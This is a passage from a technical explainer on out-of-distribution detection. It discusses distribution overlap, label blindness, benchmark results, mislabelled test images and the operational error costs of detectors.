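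Taken literally, this is too strong. Suppose there are two equally common labels and ten training examples. With probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%, all ten have the same label, and then half of all new inputs have the missing one. In the other 99.8% of cases, the training set contains both labels, so no new input can have an unseen label. The proof shows only that there is always some chance of drawing a training set that lacks a label. Averaged over training sets, the probability that a new input has an unseen label is positive, here about 0.1%, and it shrinks as the training set grows.

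The theorem also excludes overlap in the density sense, although its title mentions "overlapping OOD data". It assumes that the label is a function of the input, so identical inputs always have the same label. The set of inputs with trained labels then has probability 1 under the ID distribution and 0 under the OOD distribution, which makes the two distributions mutually singular. By "overlap", Yang and colleagues mostly mean that ID and OOD inputs have many features in common, such as two pictures of the same face with different expressions.

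Yang and colleagues' practical argument is that a collection of diseases compiled today can't include diseases that appear later, so its list of labels is certain to become incomplete. They conclude that OOD data with significant overlap are guaranteed. But this only guarantees new classes, because whether a new disease produces scans like those of an old one depends on the disease. They also mention that the risk is close to zero for a classifier of Second World War aircraft, because nobody will add to that list.

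Shared density occurs when their assumption fails. For example, two diseases may look the same on an X-ray and be distinguishable only by a blood test. If the training data include only one of them, a detector that uses only X-rays can't recognise the other. This problem can't be discovered from ID data alone, so the advice to plan for overlap is sensible, even though it doesn't follow from the theorem.

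### How a network can create overlap

Even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, the features that a network computes from them may, because the network can merge two separate distributions. Neither the network nor any other processing can remove an overlap that already exists in the inputs.

Suppose each picture shows one shape, which is equally likely to be red or blue. The classifier was trained on circles and squares, so triangles are OOD. The rule "reject triangles" makes no errors, so the shared mass of the pictures is 0. But suppose the detector uses features that record only the colour. Half of the ID pictures and half of the OOD pictures are red, so the shared mass of the features is 1. Every score computed from these features has an AUC of 0.5, and no later processing can recover the shape.

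Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call label blindness. It applies to networks trained without class labels. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from a surrogate task whose answers come from the data themselves, such as working out how far someone has rotated a picture. The theorem assumes that the input x has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the surrogate answer y₁ depends only on x₁. It treats training as minimising

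L = I(x; z) − β·I(z; y₁)

where z is the network's representation of the input and β is a positive constant. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term penalises all retained information, and the second rewards information about the surrogate task. Among representations that keep everything relevant to y₁, the smallest ones contain nothing about x₂, so I(x₂; z) = 0.

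If the class labels depend only on x₂, such a representation contains no information about them, so a detector that uses it can't distinguish trained labels from new ones. Choosing different classes as ID doesn't help, because x₁ has the same distribution in every class. In the example with coloured shapes, x₁ is the colour and x₂ is the shape.

Real networks rarely find the smallest possible representation, and the parts of a photograph are rarely independent. Yang and colleagues therefore also consider representations with a little information about the labels. They use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can predict one of K labels from z:

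H(e) + P(e)·log(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

Here P(e) is the probability of a wrong prediction, H(e) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. With four equally common labels, the error rate is at least 75% with no information and at least 58% with 0.1 bits of information. These are error rates for predicting the label. If one of the four labels is new, a detector that accepts every input is wrong on only 25% of them, so the inequality doesn't directly limit a detector's error rate.

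Training with labels doesn't remove the danger. If every circle in the training data is red and every square is blue, a network can classify them all correctly by colour alone. A red triangle may then have the same features as a circle. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had this problem with dogs.

A benchmark can also hide label blindness. Suppose 80% of the ID pictures are red, while the OOD triangles come from another collection in which 80% are blue. The colour features now have a shared mass of 0.4, and the best possible AUC is 0.80. The detector still has no information about shape and benefits only because the two collections happen to differ in colour.

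### Splitting one data set into ID and OOD classes

Yang and colleagues designed their adjacent-OOD benchmark to remove such accidental clues. They randomly pick 25% of the classes in a data set as OOD, train on the other 75%, and test whether a detector can tell the two groups apart. They repeat this with three random splits. Both groups come from the same collection, so the detector is much less likely to separate them by differences in camera or image style.

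They used pictures of faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food, and ran some of the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as well. The supervised baseline is the largest softmax probability of a network trained with labels. The other methods don't use the data set's labels for training:

- SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, and the rotation method trains it to recognise rotations. The detector then measures the distance from a test image's features to the training features, either to a near neighbour or to the centre of the whole training set (the Mahalanobis distance).
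- The diffusion method hides parts of an image, fills them in, and compares the result with the original, either pixel by pixel or with a measure of perceived similarity.
- CLIPN is a model pretrained on pictures and captions. It compares an image with the names of the ID classes, and the table includes three ways of turning the comparison into a score.

The table gives the average AUC.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
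|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised softmax | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| SimCLR, near neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Rotation, near neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.714 | 0.481 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.711 | 0.479 |
| Diffusion, perceived similarity | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 | – | – |
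| Diffusion, pixels | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.525 | – | – |
| CLIPN, softmax | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 | – | – |
| CLIPN, compete to win | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.709 | – | – |
| CLIPN, agree to differ | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 | – | – |

The same method can score close to chance or almost perfectly, depending on the OOD images. On faces and cars, the self-supervised and diffusion methods did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. But one of these methods, SimCLR with near neighbours, had an AUC of 0.981 when the ID images were cars and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10.

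CLIPN did well on cars and food, where the captions in its pretraining data often name the car model or the dish. It did poorly on facial expressions, possibly because pictures captioned "angry" often show no face.

Labels improved detection but didn't make it reliable. A common measure of reliability is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The supervised baseline had an FPR95 of 88% on faces, 89% on cars and 81% on food.

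These failures don't show that the images overlap in density. On cars, CLIPN's best score was well above the supervised baseline's, so the pictures contain distinguishing information that the baseline missed. Yang and colleagues also shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels for the networks they trained, which may have removed details such as badges. A better test for overlap would train a classifier on both groups and use its errors on new images to put an upper bound on the probability mass the groups share. Overlap is more plausible for the faces, because people may disagree about whether the same picture shows fear or surprise.

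### Near-OOD results from 2025 and 2026

Near-OOD benchmarks use images that resemble the ID images but come from other collections. The usual near-OOD sets for 1,000-class ImageNet classifiers are NINCO and SSB-hard.

The table compares near-OOD and far-OOD results from two papers, *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026). The first introduces SynOOD and compares it with NegLabel, an earlier method. The second adds a signal called PLUS to existing scores, including GEN, which is computed from the softmax probabilities. The first paper includes a third near-OOD set, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable.

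| Paper | Method | Near AUC | Far AUC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | NegLabel | 0.755 | 0.943 | 74.7% | 25.7% |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | SynOOD | 0.776 | 0.962 | 71.7% | 17.1% |
| *Don't Replace, Complement* | Largest softmax | 0.783 | 0.823 | 74.1% | 71.5% |
| *Don't Replace, Complement* | Energy | 0.648 | 0.526 | 91.1% | 95.6% |
| *Don't Replace, Complement* | GEN | 0.830 | 0.900 | 59.0% | 47.4% |
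| *Don't Replace, Complement* | GEN + PLUS | 0.850 | 0.919 | 52.6% | 37.2% |

Near-OOD images are usually harder to detect than far-OOD images, but the energy score did worse on the far-OOD sets. The difficulty of a set therefore depends on the detector as well as the images.

SynOOD creates OOD examples by using an image generator to replace the main object in a training picture with something else that fits the scene, such as flowers in place of lipsticks. It adjusts the new image using an existing detector's score, then fine-tunes a pretrained vision-language model on such images. Although the images are meant to lie close to the ID images, they helped more with far-OOD inputs. Compared with NegLabel, SynOOD lowered FPR95 by 3 points on the near-OOD sets and by almost 9 on the far-OOD sets.

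*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) looks in a network's earlier layers for information that the final layer has lost. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so the final layer may discard distinctions that earlier layers preserve. The method averages the scores of the final layer and a few earlier ones. On NINCO and SSB-hard, this raised the average AUC from 0.681 to 0.757 and cut the FPR95 from 85% to 75%. But most earlier layers, used alone, did worse than the final layer, so a detector also needs a score that can use the information in them.

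### Mistakes in the test sets

Some apparent overlap comes from labelling mistakes. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), the NINCO team inspected samples from popular OOD sets for ImageNet and found objects from ImageNet's own classes in every set. Such images make good detectors look worse than they are. If 10% of the supposed OOD images are really ID, even a perfect detector has an AUC of only 0.95 and an FPR95 of 9.5%.

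Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one strong classifier with 21 detectors on eleven full OOD sets. The lowest FPR95 on each set averages about 23%. On a cleaned collection made from samples of the same eleven sets, the lowest was 12%. The gap suggests that mistakes in the test data contributed to the errors, though it isn't a precise measure of contamination because the cleaned collection mixes the sets in different proportions.

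Conversely, some images labelled with an ImageNet class don't show one. Researchers who relabelled the 50,000 images that ImageNet reserves for testing classifiers could not confidently assign 2,597 of them to any ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues then examined these images using reverse image search, descriptions from a language model and lists of similar classes. They found that 962 did show an ImageNet class and 655 clearly showed something else. One of the 655 showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but was labelled as an electric ray. They couldn't settle on an answer for the other 980.

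The 655 images form a hard new OOD test set. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the best combination of network and detector had an FPR95 of 64%. The classifier with an FPR95 of 17% on NINCO scored 65% on these images. They aren't typical OOD inputs, because the people who labelled ImageNet had mislabelled them. The training images probably contain similar mistakes, which networks may have learned to accept.

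As with CIFAR-10, whether these images overlap with the ID distribution depends on whether that distribution includes collection mistakes. If it does, they make up about 1.3% of ImageNet's images, and the ID distribution shares at least that much mass with a distribution of such images. If it doesn't, the 655 images don't establish any overlap. The 980 undecided images are more likely to be ambiguous, although some are merely damaged or show no object.

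One experiment suggests that most of the errors on the 655 images have another cause. A vision-language model can compare an image with the names of OOD objects as well as the names of the ID classes. The best FPR95 was about 51% with OOD names generated by a language model and 6% with the correct ones. Nobody could supply the correct names in advance, so the second result doesn't describe a usable detector. But it shows that the model's features distinguish most of these objects from the ID classes when the right names are available.

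### What detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure the wrong quantity. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. An uncertainty-based detector measures how unsure the classifier is about which ID label to assign. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution, which is

P(OOD | x) = α·f_O(x) / ((1 − α)·f_I(x) + α·f_O(x))

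where f_I and f_O are the ID and OOD densities and α is the OOD fraction.

To test how well features distinguish ID from OOD inputs, researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both and tested it on new ones. With networks trained on ImageNet, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets from ID data. Even with a very large pretrained network, its AUC was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method, but a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features. The result therefore doesn't prove that the features overlap, and it is even weaker evidence that the images do.

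A second source of error is that a distance includes many irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for a particular OOD set, the AUC of a Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed OOD images to choose those features, and a set of features that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD made it worse on two other sets. This is an example in practice of the earlier result that a score can do better on some OOD distributions only by doing worse on others.

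Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is OOD, because classifiers can be uncertain about ID inputs and confident about OOD ones. An ordinary ImageNet picture with several objects has more than one reasonable label, so the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Uncertainty scores distinguished such pictures from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about OOD pictures of striped textures as about ID images.

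Collecting more in-distribution (ID) data can make out-of-distribution (OOD) detection worse. Some detection methods measure how much a model's predictions vary across the parameter values that fit the training data. With more data, fewer values fit, so the predictions vary less. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

A classifier with an extra class for everything else can still miss OOD inputs that resemble one of its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

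They recommend methods that aim to estimate P(OOD | x) directly. This is difficult because the formula contains f_O and α, which can't be determined from ID data. Every such method therefore needs an assumption or some data about OOD inputs. Even knowing the exact probability wouldn't bring the error rate below the floor set by overlap.

### Why a benchmark AUC may not carry over

Some detectors learn from OOD examples, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same OOD data set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, checked how much of the benefit of this training remains when the OOD test images come from a data set not used to train the detector. They fitted detectors to the features of 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six trained on CIFAR-100, and compared the detectors with a score that uses no OOD data.

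| Detector | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, unseen OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, unseen OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No OOD data | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 summary measures, linear | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| All features, linear | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| All features, neural network | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting a linear detector to all the features seemed to raise the AUC by 0.14, but it lowered the AUC by 0.06 on unseen OOD sets because the detector had mostly learned to recognise one OOD data set.

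Lee and Kang explain this with a formula for linear detectors. Let Δ be the step from the average ID features to the average features of the OOD set in the test. Let θ be the angle between this step and the average step to the other OOD sets. The separation that a detector loses when it learns from the other sets is then

‖Δ‖·(1 − cos θ)

where both lengths and angles take the spread of the features into account. If all OOD sets lie in the same direction from the ID data, nothing is lost. With a length of 3.55 and a cosine of 0.49, which are close to the averages they found when using all the features of the ImageNet networks, the loss is about 1.8 standard deviations.

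When Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on a separate OOD set, the results on other sets were almost the same as without tuning.

### A million inputs a day

A benchmark result also gives little information about how many errors a detector will make in use. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and 1% are OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector wrongly rejects 5% of the 990,000 ID inputs, which is 49,500 false alarms a day. At SynOOD's detection rate for far-OOD inputs, it catches about 8,300 of the 10,000 OOD inputs. At the rate for near-OOD inputs, it catches about 2,800, so about 95% of its rejections are false alarms.

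A better detector could improve on these numbers, but overlap limits how much. Suppose the detector is as good as possible and, as in the running example, a fifth of each distribution lies in a shared region where the two densities are equal. That region then receives 198,000 ID inputs and 2,000 OOD inputs a day, and the detector can't distinguish the two kinds.

| OOD fraction | ID inputs in shared region | OOD inputs in shared region | Errors if accepted | Errors if rejected |
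|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 misses | 198,000 false alarms |
| 60% | 80,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 misses | 80,000 false alarms |

Accepting inputs in the overlap region causes far fewer errors than rejecting them when α is 1%, but rejecting them is better when α is 60%. Only α differs between the two cases, and the inputs in the region look the same in both.

One kind of error may do more harm than the other. At an OOD fraction of 1%, rejecting the region is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed tumour could be that harmful, but someone still has to deal with the false alarms. If a person takes 30 seconds to check each rejected input, checking the region's 200,000 daily inputs takes about 1,670 hours, the work of more than 200 people.

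### When the old labels still hold

A classifier can still label an accepted OOD input correctly. Suppose the 2,000 OOD inputs in the shared region are scans from a new hospital, showing diseases the classifier was trained to recognize. If the same scan still indicates the same disease, the classifier is as accurate on these scans as on identical scans from the old hospital. At a 5% error rate, accepting them produces 100 wrong labels, while rejecting them discards 1,900 correct ones. If the scans instead show a disease the classifier was not trained on, all 2,000 labels are wrong.

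A detector's error rate includes every accepted OOD input, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the inputs from a second data set, SNLI, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. They count this as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so many of the model's answers may have been correct. Whether rejecting the SNLI inputs would have helped depends on the model's accuracy on them.

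Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in their recommendations. For noisy images or images from another hospital, they suggest that a model that still works is often more useful than one that raises an alarm. The two aims can conflict. In one of their experiments, training a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of OOD images improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the old classes.

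### What can reduce the errors

If the overlap exists only in the features, a better network can remove it. Training with class labels helps the network keep the features that distinguish the classes, and pretraining on many classes usually helps too. If the inputs themselves overlap, the system needs other information about them.

Context can help distinguish ID from OOD inputs that look alike. For example, a hospital might combine a scan with a blood test. Suppose the test also has a shared mass of 0.2, with equal ID and OOD densities in its shared region, and its result is independent of the scan within each group. Then only 4% of each group is ambiguous on both. In the example with a million inputs, accepting the ambiguous ones causes 400 misses instead of 2,000, and rejecting them causes 39,600 false alarms instead of 198,000. The benefit is smaller if the test mostly repeats what the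 scan already shows.

An estimate of α helps the operator choose between accepting and rejecting. Suppose α is 1% and experts examine 2,000 randomly chosen inputs. If they can identify the OOD ones, they will find about 20, and the estimate will have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that OOD inputs are a small minority. Between such checks, the operator can monitor batches of unlabelled inputs for signs that α may have changed.

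OOD examples are most useful when they resemble the inputs the system will receive. Lee and Kang's results suggest testing a detector on several kinds of OOD data that were not used in its design. Even then, the test results apply only to inputs like those tested.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detectors vary with the network and with how far the OOD inputs are from the training data. They developed a way to predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a network's features, without OOD data for that network. On a new type of network, the best detector on the shortlist performed much closer to the best available detector than any single fixed choice did. But an operator without OOD data wouldn't know which detector on the shortlist was best.

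The system can also abstain and pass an ambiguous input to a person. This prevents a wrong automatic label, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If two diseases produce identical X-rays, a doctor can't tell them apart from the X-ray alone, but can order a blood test or ask about the patient's history.
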